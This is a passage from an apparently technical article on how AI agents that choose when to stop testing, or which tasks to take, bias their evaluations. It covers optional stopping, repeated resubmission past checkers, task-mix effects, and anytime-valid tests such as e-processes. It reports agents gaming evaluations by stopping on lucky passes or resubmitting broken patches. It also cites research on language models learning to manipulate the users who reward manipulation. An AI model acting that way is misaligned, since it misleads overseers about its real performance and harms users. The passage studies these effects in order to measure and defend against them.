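Shin and colleagues extend the result to any "optimistic" stopping rule, meaning one where a better outcome on any run can only make the agent stop sooner. Such a rule needn't involve the average, and could be to stop once the latest run and the one two before it have both passed. An agent that instead stops at the first failure makes its patches look worse than they are, and the half-working patch would average a measured pass rate of 31%. These directions hold when the agent controls only when to stop. If it also chooses what to sample, the error can go either way, as the next section explains.

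### Why pooling the runs helps

The company can remove the error in the first example by dividing total passes by total runs. In 1,000 episodes, the agent would make about 2,000 test runs, of which 1,000 would pass, giving a pass rate of about 50%.

This works because of an identity named after Abraham Wald, the statistician who studied the bombers. Let N be the number of test runs in an episode and S the number of passes. Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i passes and 0 if it fails, and let Aᵢ be 1 if run i takes place at all. Then S is the sum of all the products AᵢXᵢ. The agent decides whether to make run i by looking only at earlier runs, so Aᵢ is independent of Xᵢ and E[AᵢXᵢ] = μE[Aᵢ]. Since the Aᵢ add up to N, adding over all i gives

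E[S] = μ E[N].

On average, then, passes are the right share of runs whatever the stopping rule. The bias appears only when the company divides S by N within each episode and then averages. Let M = S/N be the pass rate in one episode. Since MN = S, Wald's identity says that E[MN] = μE[N]. The covariance of M and N is E[MN] − E[M]E[N], so

E[M] − μ = −Cov(M, N) / E[N].

In the first example, MN is always 1 because every episode has exactly one pass, and E[N] is 2. The covariance is 1 − 0.69 × 2, or about −0.39. Dividing by E[N] and changing the sign gives the 19-point error. The covariance is negative because short episodes have high pass rates. Averaging over episodes gives an episode of one lucky run as much weight as an episode of eight runs, while pooling gives every run the same weight.

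Wald's identity requires that the agent be unable to foresee the next result. An agent breaks this condition if it notices that tests pass more often when the server is quiet and waits for those moments to run them. Pooling the results then overstates how well the patch works at ordinary times.

The average number of runs must also be finite, but it is infinite under the rule "stop when more than half have passed" if the true pass rate is 50%. Every episode then ends with exactly one more pass than failures, whereas the identity would require passes and failures to balance on average. Limiting the number of runs restores the balance because the episodes that reach the limit have many more failures than passes.

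Pooling has a more practical weakness when patches differ in quality. Suppose half of the patches pass 90% of the time and half pass 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. An agent that stops at the first pass makes about 1.1 runs on each good patch and 10 on each bad one. The pooled rate is 2 passes in 11.1 runs, or 18%, because bad patches account for most of the runs. Averaging each episode's pass rate gives 60%, which is also wrong. The company can instead use only the first run of each episode. The agent has seen no results before that run, so first runs pass 50% of the time on average. This discards data but gives each patch equal weight.

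### When a limit stops the agent

Real agents don't rerun tests forever. Suppose the company allows at most three runs of the half-working patch. Seven in eight episodes end with a pass, and the rest fail all three runs. The average pass rate per episode is now 67%, but it is 76% among the episodes that end with a pass and 0% among those that don't.

*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves a general version of this for sampling that stops at a limit, or earlier if the average crosses an upper boundary. The average is too high over all episodes and among those that crossed the boundary, but too low among those that reached the limit.

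A company that drops the episodes that reached the limit therefore adds the selection effect from the previous section to the one from optional stopping. Pooling no longer helps, because the pooled rate is exactly 50% with all episodes included but 64% without the ones that failed three times. Wald's identity applies to the full set of episodes, including the cut-off ones that test software is most likely to discard.

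### Twenty chances to pass

The second harm is false positives in tests that are supposed to keep bad work out. Suppose a checker approves a broken patch 5% of the time. If an agent submits 20 broken patches and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Suppose the agent can solve 600 of the 1,000 tickets and the checker always approves a working patch. If the agent makes one attempt at each of the other 400 tickets, the checker approves about 20 broken patches. If the agent makes up to 20 attempts at each, the checker approves about 257. The share of tickets with an approved patch rises from 62% to 86%, even though the agent has not solved any more tickets. The checker is as accurate as before on each patch, but the extra attempts give it more chances to approve a broken one.

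Independence between attempts is a strong assumption here. A checker that always rejects a certain kind of bug will reject every rewrite that contains it, and if it always misses the bug, the first attempt will pass whatever the limit is. Reruns of a flaky test on the same code are closer to independent when the result depends on timing or network conditions that change between runs. A later section covers how a system that generates and checks its own work should decide when to release it.

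### Testing as the data come in

An agent may also keep all its results and test them again after each new one. Suppose it has changed a program and wants to show that the new version is faster. It times the old and new versions side by side, calculates a p-value from all the timings so far, and repeats until the p-value is below 5%. The null hypothesis is that the two versions are equally fast. If that is true, a single test has a 5% chance of rejecting it.

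Successive tests share most of their data, so their results tend to agree, and the chance of a false positive grows more slowly than with independent tests. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much more slowly. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces their figures for a 5% threshold and a test after every observation. These are shown below beside the figures for independent tests. "Pass/fail" data would record only which version was faster each time, and "measurements" would be the differences in running time, assuming they follow a bell curve.

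| Number of tests | Independent tests | Growing set of pass/fail results | Growing set of measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 64% | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 92% | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 22.7% | 37.4% |

Pass/fail data prevent false positives only for the first few comparisons. At a 5% threshold, the agent can't reject the null hypothesis before the sixth comparison, because even five wins in a row have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%. After that, the false-positive rate climbs as testing continues. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the pass/fail calculation with 10,000 simulations for each setting and found a false-positive rate of about 26% after 150 tests, or 6.6% with a 1% threshold.

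A stricter threshold only delays the problem, because an agent that can keep collecting data indefinitely will eventually reject a true null hypothesis at any fixed threshold. For measurements, the correlation between the test statistic after m observations and the one after a larger number n is √(m/n). Between 100 and 101 observations it is 0.995, so the second test adds almost nothing. Between 100 and 10,000 it is only 0.1, because most of the data are new, and the second test gives the agent a nearly independent 5% chance of a false rejection. The agent gets another such chance at a million observations, another at a hundred million, and so on without end. The law of the iterated logarithm makes this precise. In practice the wait may be very long, so the table is a better guide for an agent with a limited budget.

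The standard remedy in medical trials is to fix the number of tests in advance and use a lower threshold for each. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recall that McPherson showed ten tests at 5% raise the overall false positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% per test brings it back to 5%. He also advised specifying the number and timing of the tests in the trial plan. An agent that decides how often to test its results has no such plan, and a threshold set for ten tests is too lenient if the agent runs a hundred.

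Controlling the false-positive rate doesn't remove bias from the estimates. Shin and colleagues simulated a comparison of two options, using a test designed to keep the false-positive rate at 10% under continuous monitoring. The test stopped early when the first option looked sufficiently better. Over 10,000 repetitions, the first option's average was too high and the second's too low, both when the options were equal and when the first really was better. A company could therefore use a valid test to conclude that a new version is faster and still overestimate how much faster it is.

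### Does the stopping rule matter to the evidence?

Some statisticians deny that stopping rules should affect what anyone concludes from data. In a small example of the dispute, a company wants evidence that a patch passes its test more than half the time, and the log shows nine passes and three failures, with a failure last. If the agent had planned to make 12 runs, the p-value for the null hypothesis that the pass rate is at most 50% is 7.3%. If it had planned to stop at the third failure, the p-value is 3.3%. The 12 results are the same under both plans, but only the second p-value is below the usual 5% threshold.

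The p-values differ because they depend on results that didn't happen. Under the first plan, a more extreme result would be 10, 11 or 12 passes in 12 runs. Under the second, it would be more runs before the third failure.

Under the *likelihood principle*, these imagined results are irrelevant. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown rate θ. For both plans it is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Only the constant in front differs, 220 for the first plan and 55 for the second, and it doesn't affect which values of θ fit the data better. According to the principle, the two logs therefore contain the same evidence about θ. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The likelihood principle*, defend this view and its consequence for optional stopping, the stopping rule principle, which is that the reason for ending an experiment shouldn't affect the conclusions.

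Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would lead to errors in repeated use, find this consequence hard to accept. Error Statistics' *U-Phil* (2012) describes a researcher who samples until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% threshold, and first reaches it after 169 observations. Under the likelihood principle, this result is equivalent to the same average from a study that fixed 169 observations in advance. But when there is no effect, the fixed study reaches the threshold 5% of the time. As the table shows, a researcher who tests after every observation has a 37% chance of reaching it within the first 100, and a higher chance within 169. A frequentist would say that this researcher's result is weaker evidence of an effect, because testing after every observation so often reaches the threshold without one.

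The frequentist calculation is awkward with an agent because the company usually doesn't know what the agent would have done if the results had been different. Asking the agent may not help much, since it may have had no fixed plan. But the company can run the agent many times on code it knows is broken and count how many runs end with a pass. This gives the false-positive rate of the whole procedure without anyone writing down the stopping rule.

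### The Bayesian defence

Bayesians use probability to express degrees of belief, which they update with data. To compare two hypotheses, they multiply the odds they gave before seeing the data (the prior odds) by the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The result is the posterior odds. Any constant that comes from the stopping rule appears in both probabilities, so it cancels.

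Suppose a patch is either reliable and passes 90% of the time, or unreliable and passes 50%. The agent stops at the first pass, and the log shows two failures followed by a pass. This log has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if the patch is reliable and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is unreliable. The Bayes factor is about 14 to 1 in favour of "unreliable", even though the agent made sure to finish on a pass.

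This defence requires the full log. If the agent reports only the final pass, the report is no evidence about the patch, because the agent would have finished on a pass with either kind. An analyst who treats that pass as a single ordinary run will wrongly calculate 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1 in favour of "reliable". The constant also doesn't cancel if the agent decides to stop because of something it knows about the patch that isn't in the log.

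In *Optional stopping*, Rouder (2014) tested the Bayesian claim with simulations. Half of his simulated experiments had no effect and half had an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Each continued until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or until it had 25 observations. He then grouped the experiments by their final odds and counted how many in each group came from each hypothesis. If the odds are accurate, experiments ending at 10 to 1 for an effect should come from the "effect" half ten times as often as from the other half. They did, within simulation error, as they also did when he fixed the sample size at 10.

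Rouder was answering critics who had shown that optional stopping changes how often a Bayes factor reaches a given size. He accepts that it does but considers this a frequentist objection, because a Bayesian cares whether posterior odds of 10 to 1 are still accurate. He also simulated experiments that stopped when the p-value fell below 5% or after 25 observations, and the false-positive rate was 11.5%. The odds can stay accurate even though this rate rises, because the false-positive rate is the share of experiments without an effect that seem to show one, whereas posterior odds describe how often an effect is real among experiments with the same result.

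A company evaluating an agent may need both figures. It can use the posterior odds to decide whether to merge a particular patch. But to predict how many broken patches will get past a checker next month, it has to account for how persistently the agent resubmits them.

### When the Bayesian defence fails

Rouder's simulations drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) argues that this makes the simulations much less reassuring for most Bayesian analyses, because few researchers have a prior that expresses what they believe. Most use a default prior, a standard formula they choose partly for mathematical convenience.

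They therefore apply a stricter check, called strong calibration, which tests whether the posterior odds are still right when the true effect has a particular, reasonable value. In one simulation, a new fertiliser changed the average height of wheat by a fixed amount, and the analysis used a popular default prior that didn't fully reflect anyone's beliefs. With a fixed sample size, the odds were slightly wrong. When sampling stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or at 25 observations, they were much further off, and experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence. Optional stopping had made the result more sensitive to the prior.

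Other default priors depend on the design of the experiment, which makes it unclear which prior to use. This affects pass/fail data, the usual kind in agent evaluation. The Jeffreys prior, a common default for an unknown success rate, has one form if the agent makes a fixed number of runs and another if it stops at the first pass, so an analyst who uses it can't ignore the stopping rule. The fixed-number form also gives surprisingly high probability to extreme rates, with about ten times as much on rates within one point of 0% or 100% as on rates between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet at the odds it implies, and most refused.

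They do find that optional stopping causes no trouble for someone whose prior matches their real beliefs, or for certain priors on quantities that both hypotheses share, such as the amount of measurement noise. A company with a long record of reviewed patches is better placed than most researchers because it can base its prior on how often past patches were reliable. Its posterior odds would then be right on average for similar patches. But the record may not fit a new agent, or the same agent on harder tickets, and frequent optional stopping makes a poorly fitting prior more harmful.

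De Heide and Grünwald also point out that some Bayes factors, but not all, limit the frequentist false positive rate under optional stopping. E-processes, which a later section covers, guarantee this by design.

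## What goes wrong when the agent affects which tasks it receives?

An evaluator can score every episode and still misjudge an agent that influences its own task mix. Suppose half of the software company's tickets are easy and half are hard, and its coding agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If the agent works through the whole queue, its success rate is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

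If it picks its own tickets and 80% of its picks are easy, the rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

The agent's ability is the same in both cases, but the overall success rate could rise even if the agent had got worse. If its success rates fell to 85% and 25%, the easier mix would give an overall rate of 73%, so the company would see a 13-point improvement in an agent that had declined on both kinds of ticket. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

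### Fixed weights for each task type

The company can remove this error by calculating a success rate for each type of ticket and combining the rates with fixed weights. With the queue's 50/50 proportions as weights, the estimate is 60% whatever mix the agent picked. This is inverse-probability weighting again, with the ticket's type as the recorded data. The weights have to come from something the agent can't change, such as the tickets customers filed. If the agent also writes tickets, as the lead session does in Claude Code's shared task list, it can change the queue's proportions too.

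A coding agent's acceptance rate can depend on its mix of tasks. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project can merge or reject. Projects accepted 82.1% of the agents' documentation changes but only 66.1% of their new features. The agents' task mixes also differed and changed over time. From the early to the late part of the data, the share of new features in Claude Code's work rose by 18 percentage points and the share of documentation fell by 23. At the average acceptance rates, moving 18% of an agent's work from documentation to features would lower its overall rate by about 3 points.

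That effect is modest, and task mix doesn't explain every difference between agents. Projects accepted 77.9% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 61.6% of those from Devin, another coding agent. Much of this gap comes from bug fixes, where the rates were 83.0% and 45.6%. Reweighting task types can't remove a difference within one type. Devin's acceptance rate was slightly higher on test-writing tasks, however. Pinna and colleagues recommend that studies report task mixes and compare agents within each type. They also warn that acceptance is not the same as quality, and that reviewers may be less strict about documentation.

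As with missing scores, weighting fails if the agent avoids a type of task altogether or selects on something the labels don't record. If it picks hard tickets with unusually clear descriptions and succeeds on 50% of them instead of 30%, the weighted estimate is 70%, which is 10 percentage points too high.

It is hard to know when the labels are detailed enough. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether projects merge agents' pull requests more often when a human is listed as co-author. Across 33,596 pull requests from five agents, the merge rate was 53.8% with a co-author and 79.8% without one. But Codex submitted almost two thirds of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and rarely listed co-authors. When a co-author was listed, the merge rate was 41 percentage points higher for GitHub Copilot's pull requests and 34 points higher for Devin's.

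Those gaps mostly disappeared with further controls. Comparing pull requests in the same repository cut Devin's gap to 1.6 points. Copilot's was still 36 points, but it fell to 4.8 among pull requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), because many of the single-commit pull requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts. Only 38 of Copilot's multi-commit pull requests had no co-author, so Yu and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. An analyst who had stopped after separating the agents would have reported a large benefit from co-authorship.

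### Doing more of what has worked

An agent may also shift its work towards methods that have worked well. Suppose it has two ways to fix a bug, A and B, and each works half the time. It tries each method on one ticket, then handles a third ticket with whichever did better, choosing at random if they tied. The table shows the average success rate the company would record for method A and for whichever method looks better at the end.

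| Results on the first two tickets | Recorded rate for A | Recorded rate for the better-looking method |
|---|---|---|
| A works, B fails | 75% | 75% |
| A fails, B works | 0% | 75% |
| Both work | 87.5% | 100% |
| Both fail | 12.5% | 25% |
| Average of the four cases | 44% | 69% |

Both methods have a true rate of 50%. The company underestimates A if it decides in advance to report on A, and overestimates the winner if it reports on the winner.

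If an agent keeps using a method after good luck and drops it after bad luck, its measured averages tend to be too low, because later results dilute the good luck but not the bad. Optional stopping, where the agent stops testing once the results look good, has the opposite effect because it dilutes bad luck. Reporting the winner's score adds an upward error, since the method that looks better has usually been lucky, and this error grows with the number of methods. If ten methods are equally good and the agent measures each once, with normally distributed errors, the best measurement is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

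The theorem of Shin and colleagues covers all three effects. It uses a table that lists in advance every result each method would give, and a quantity that equals 1/N if the company reports on method A and 0 if it doesn't, where N is the number of times the agent uses A. Suppose that improving one of A's results in the table, with everything else in the table unchanged, can never lower this quantity. Then, over the cases where the company reports on A, A's average is on average too high or correct. If the improvement can never raise the quantity, A's average is on average too low or correct in those cases. The theorem assumes that the agent uses at least once every method the company might report on.

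Each effect follows from this rule. If the agent uses successful methods more often, a better result raises N and lowers 1/N, so the bias is downward. If a better result makes the agent stop sooner, N falls and 1/N rises, so the bias is upward. If a better result makes the company more likely to report on A, the quantity can rise from 0 to 1/N, so the bias is also upward.

When an agent does several of these things at once, a better result may make the company more likely to report on A but also raise N. The larger effect determines whether the average reported rate is too high or too low. In the example above, reporting the winner raises the average more than the agent's choices lower it. But if the company picks a method mainly on price and ends up with the better-looking one only 55% of the time, the average reported rate is 46%, which is too low.

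The sign of the bias is known for some procedures, such as lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several options. It keeps sampling the option with the highest average plus an allowance for uncertainty, stops when it has sampled one option far more than the others together, and reports that option. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported option's average is biased upward for any number of options. They were partly responding to a 2018 paper by Nie and colleagues, which showed that adaptively collected data have a downward bias when the option and stopping time are fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues worry that this result could lead practitioners to believe that their estimates are conservative.

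If the agent repeats the three-ticket experiment many times, the company can correct the estimate for method A by pooling A's results from every repetition, because Wald's identity applies to each method separately. Pooling doesn't correct the estimate for the winning method, so the company needs to try that method on fresh tickets.

### Learners that change their own inputs

So far the agent has chosen from a fixed supply of tasks, but a system can also change the supply. A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the change that a system causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". This shift isn't always bad, since a collision warning system that works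 also changes its own inputs by preventing crashes.

Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a learner would exploit such a shift to raise its score. They built simple environments, which they called unit tests, where the answer would be easy to see. In one, the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
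|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but reduces the reward on the next step by a full point. The learner's objective counts only the current reward, so it should always defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is giving up current reward for more reward later.

Ordinary training almost always passed the test, but adding *population-based training* often led to failure. This method trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. Each learner was still trained only on its current reward, but the copying step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. A different outer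 training loop, which used the REINFORCE algorithm, caused the same problem when it maximised reward over several steps, but not when it maximised reward over only one.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any outer loop, cooperating about 80–90% of the time in those three. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so its experience was mostly of cooperation following cooperation (reward 0) and defection following defection (reward −½). This made cooperating look about as good as defecting, even though defecting gives a higher reward in either row of the table.

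As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that when one learner cooperates, another benefits. It brought cooperation close to the normal level in the unit tests, though one set-up with ten learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in their simulated news recommender. There, population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also sped up changes in the readers' interests and in who used the service. The audience typically ended up as a single type of reader, so an accuracy score from that point would cover only the readers who were left.

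These experiments used small learners in artificial worlds, and the researchers had built the shift into the news simulation. They are now mainly of historical interest, but later work found related behaviour in language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Its results suggest that a model may learn to manipulate only the users who reward manipulation, even if they are a very small fraction of all users. A company that checks only the average conversation could easily miss this.

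### Forecasts that affect the task mix

The task mix can also change because people react to the evaluation. Suppose the company forecasts that its agent will succeed on 78% of tickets. Engineers decide that the agent is reliable and give it the small jobs they used to do themselves. The mix becomes 80% easy, and the forecast comes true. If the company had forecast 60%, the engineers might have kept those jobs, which would have left the mix at 50/50 and made that forecast come true. Either forecast can be accurate without any change in the agent's ability.

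This is *performative prediction*, in which a model influences the data used to judge it. Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), though economists had studied the question in the 1950s. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an election forecast that changes how people vote. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable. An accurate forecast for an agent may therefore be little evidence that the company is giving it the right work.

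### Developers who withheld tasks

Task choice can make even a randomised experiment unreliable, as a study of human programmers shows. METR found that in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to complete tasks (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). It began a larger study in August 2025, but concluded six months later that the new data were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

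METR's study had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Randomising makes the comparison fair among the submitted tasks, but developers chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others declined to take part, and METR thinks cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour made this worse.

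Among the ten developers who returned from the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. The missing tasks are mostly ones where developers expected AI to help a lot, so METR believes its estimates probably understate the true time savings.

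The size of the error is unknown because nobody measured the withheld tasks. Suppose developers withheld a fifth of their tasks and AI would have halved the time on those. If all tasks took equally long without AI, a 4% time saving on the submitted tasks would mean a 13% saving across all tasks. But developers may misjudge how much time AI would save, and METR's first study found their estimates of their own speed-up quite unreliable. METR also notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

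Selection also happened after the randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is, which again leads to underestimating the benefit of AI.

METR has since tried one of the alternatives it listed, giving everyone the same task. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training a model and randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants couldn't choose their task, and since everyone had an AI model, nobody had reason to avoid the study for fear of working without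 one. But the result covers a single task, so it can't show the average speed-up across developers' normal work.

### Separating skill from exposure

An agent that picks its own tasks may be good at picking, or may just be working where success is easy. *Agent Policy-Value Audit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to tell these apart for agents that trade shares. The agent in the study reads social media posts before a company announces its earnings, and can then override a simple rule for whether to buy the share, bet against it or stay out. The researchers scored both the agent and the rule on 723 announcements by 44 US companies. Averaged over all of them, the agent earned 15.2 basis points (0.152 percentage points) more than the rule before trading costs.

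The agent overrode the rule 310 times, and in 294 of those cases it bought a share that the rule did not buy. The shares that the rule did not buy rose by an average of 67 basis points around the announcement, so an agent that bought some of them at random would also have beaten the rule.

The audit therefore compares the agent with random choices instead of with zero. It keeps the number of each type of change, such as the 294 switches from staying out to buying, and reassigns the changes at random among announcements where the rule had taken the same position. Random choices of this kind would earn 60.1 basis points per change. The agent earned 35.5. Spread over all 723 announcements, these figures become 25.8 and 15.2:

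15.2 (total gain) = 25.8 (exposure) − 10.6 (selection).

The agent's whole advantage over the rule thus came from the types of trade it made. Its choice of announcements did slightly worse than chance, but luck could easily explain the shortfall, since about a third of the random reassignments did worse than the agent. The data are also too noisy to rule out a small amount of skill in choosing announcements. Even the total gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −45 to +69 basis points.

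Chen and colleagues tested the audit on simulated agents that made the same types of trade on real returns. Among agents with no skill at picking announcements, a conventional test of whether the gain was above zero wrongly found skill in 11.6% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the audit, which was close to the intended 5%. Among skilled agents, which made 60% of their added purchases on shares that rose, the audit detected skill 78% of the time and the conventional test 85%. A larger sample increases the conventional test's false positives, because the test detects a nonzero gain more reliably but can't distinguish skill from other sources of that gain. In the most extreme simulations, the conventional test found skill in up to 88% of unskilled agents, while the audit's rate stayed between 4% and 7%.

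The audit assumes that an unskilled agent is equally likely to change any of the announcements in a group. Real agents may prefer some announcements, such as those for volatile shares. In simulations where such preferences were related to returns, the audit found skill in only 1–2% of cases, so it can be too cautious and miss real skill. It also doesn't protect against leaked information. When simulated agents could see part of the price movement before deciding, the audit wrongly found skill in 65% of cases, until the researchers scored only the later part of the movement.

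The audit would be harder to apply to the coding agent. Chen and colleagues could calculate what any trade would have earned because share prices are public and the agent's trades were too small to affect them. The software company doesn't know how its agent would have done on tickets it never attempted, so the company would first have to run the agent on a sample of them.

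## Which statistical guarantees survive a stopping time chosen by the agent?

Ordinary tests and confidence intervals become unreliable when an agent uses its results to decide when to stop. Since the 1940s, statisticians have developed tests that stay valid no matter when data collection stops, and evaluators of language models have begun to use them. These tests protect against an agent that chooses when to stop, but not against one that leaves out episodes. If enough failures go unscored, the tests will almost certainly confirm a false claim.

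### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald, who worked on the bombers, also devised the first well-known test of this kind, for quality control in industry. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose the software company wants to know whether its agent's success rate is 50% or 75%. After each episode, it divides the probability of the results so far if the rate is 75% by their probability if the rate is 50%. Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

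The company stops when the ratio leaves a fixed range. If it accepts a probability α of wrongly concluding 75% and a probability β of wrongly concluding 50%, Wald's limits for the range are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 10%, these are 18 and 0.105. The company would conclude 75% after eight straight successes and 50% after four straight failures, while mixed results would take longer. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

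The sample size in Wald's test depends on the data, but only through a rule that the company sets in advance. An agent may stop for other reasons, such as an exhausted budget or favorable results. Treating the test as a bet gives a guarantee that holds whatever the agent's reason for stopping.

### A bet against the null hypothesis

Let the null hypothesis be that the agent's success rate is at most 50%. A gambler who doubts this starts with $1. Before each episode she stakes half her money, at even odds, on a success. Her money grows by a factor of 1.5 after a success and shrinks by a factor of 0.5 after a failure, as the ratio does in Wald's test. If the success rate is p, the average factor is

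p × 1.5 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + p.

This is exactly 1 at a rate of 50% and less than 1 at lower rates. So if the null hypothesis is true, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and no rule for when to stop betting can leave her with more than $1 on average. If she ends up with $20, either she was very lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

Her money is an example of an *e-process*, a sequence E₀, E₁, E₂, … that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and satisfies E[E_τ] ≤ 1 at every stopping time τ if the null hypothesis is true. A stopping time is any rule that decides whether to stop based only on what has happened so far. The gambler may change her stake between episodes, as long as she sets it before she sees the result. Ramdas and Wang (2024) note in their textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that such quantities have been around for most of a century, although the names "e-value" and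 "e-process" are only a few years old.

The limit on false positives is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939:

P(sup E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

Here sup E is the highest value the evidence ever reaches. If the null hypothesis is true and α = 5%, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 1/α = 20, even if the agent tests after every episode for as long as it likes.

The proof applies Markov's inequality, an elementary bound on averages, at a stopping time, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains. For any number of episodes n, suppose we stop when the evidence first reaches 1/α, or after n episodes if it hasn't. This is a stopping time, so the average value of the evidence at the stop is at most 1. Let P be the probability that the evidence reaches 1/α within n episodes. In those cases the value at the stop is at least 1/α, and in all others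 it is at least 0, so the average is at least P/α. Therefore P/α ≤ 1, which means P ≤ α. Since this holds for every n, it also holds for an endless run.

In the example, seven straight successes bring the evidence to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, which passes the threshold of 20. With one failure, the agent needs ten successes, and each further failure raises the number of successes needed by about 1.7. If the true rate is exactly 50%, the chance of ever passing 20 is between 3.3% and 5%, because the evidence is always between 20 and 30 when it first passes the threshold.

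The size of the stake affects only how fast the evidence for a true effect grows. Staking half is ideal if the true rate is 75%, and the evidence then reaches 20 after about 24 episodes on average. But if the true rate is 60%, this stake is too large and the evidence tends to shrink, even though the null hypothesis is false. A stake of one fifth, with factors of 1.2 and 0.8, would work but would need about 150 episodes. A company that doesn't know what rate to expect can divide the starting dollar among several stakes and add up the results, and the total is still a fair bet because each part is one.

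### A moment chosen afterwards

An agent doesn't have to follow a stopping time. It could finish 500 episodes, read the log, and report only the first 212 because the evidence peaked there. That choice depends on results after episode 212, so the definition of an e-process does not cover it.

The limit on false positives holds however the agent chooses when to stop. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, prove that a limit on the probability of error at every stopping time is equivalent to the same limit at any moment, including one picked with knowledge of the future. They credit the result to earlier work by Howard and colleagues, whose *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) contains a version of it. Intuitively, if the evidence never reached a threshold such as 20, nobody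 can pick a moment when it did, even in hindsight.

The guarantee on the average size of the evidence is less robust. Ramdas and colleagues show that this average can exceed 1 at moments chosen in hindsight, which matters when an agent combines experiments. The agent may multiply the final evidence from two experiments, because this is like a gambler taking her money from one table to the next, but it may not multiply the peak evidence from each. If the evidence moves in small steps and both null hypotheses are true, the product of the two peaks reaches 20 about 20% of the time. A company can therefore accept a claim that the evidence passed 20 at any point in a complete log, but should multiply only the values at which the agent stopped.

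E-processes are central to tests that stay valid at any stopping time. Ramdas and colleagues prove that any such test either relies on nonnegative martingales, explicitly or implicitly, or is no better than one that does. A *martingale* models a gambler's money in a fair game.

### Confidence sequences

A company usually wants an estimate as well as a verdict. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every episode, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value only at one sample size, fixed in advance. Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967.

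One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against each possible success rate separately, starting each bet with a stake of 1. The interval after t episodes contains every rate for which the bet's value has stayed below 20. The true rate is excluded only if the bet against it reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that ever happening to 5%.

The cost is width. For measurements that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, Ramdas and colleagues give a sequence that extends

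√((1 + 1/t) × log((t + 1)/α²) / t)

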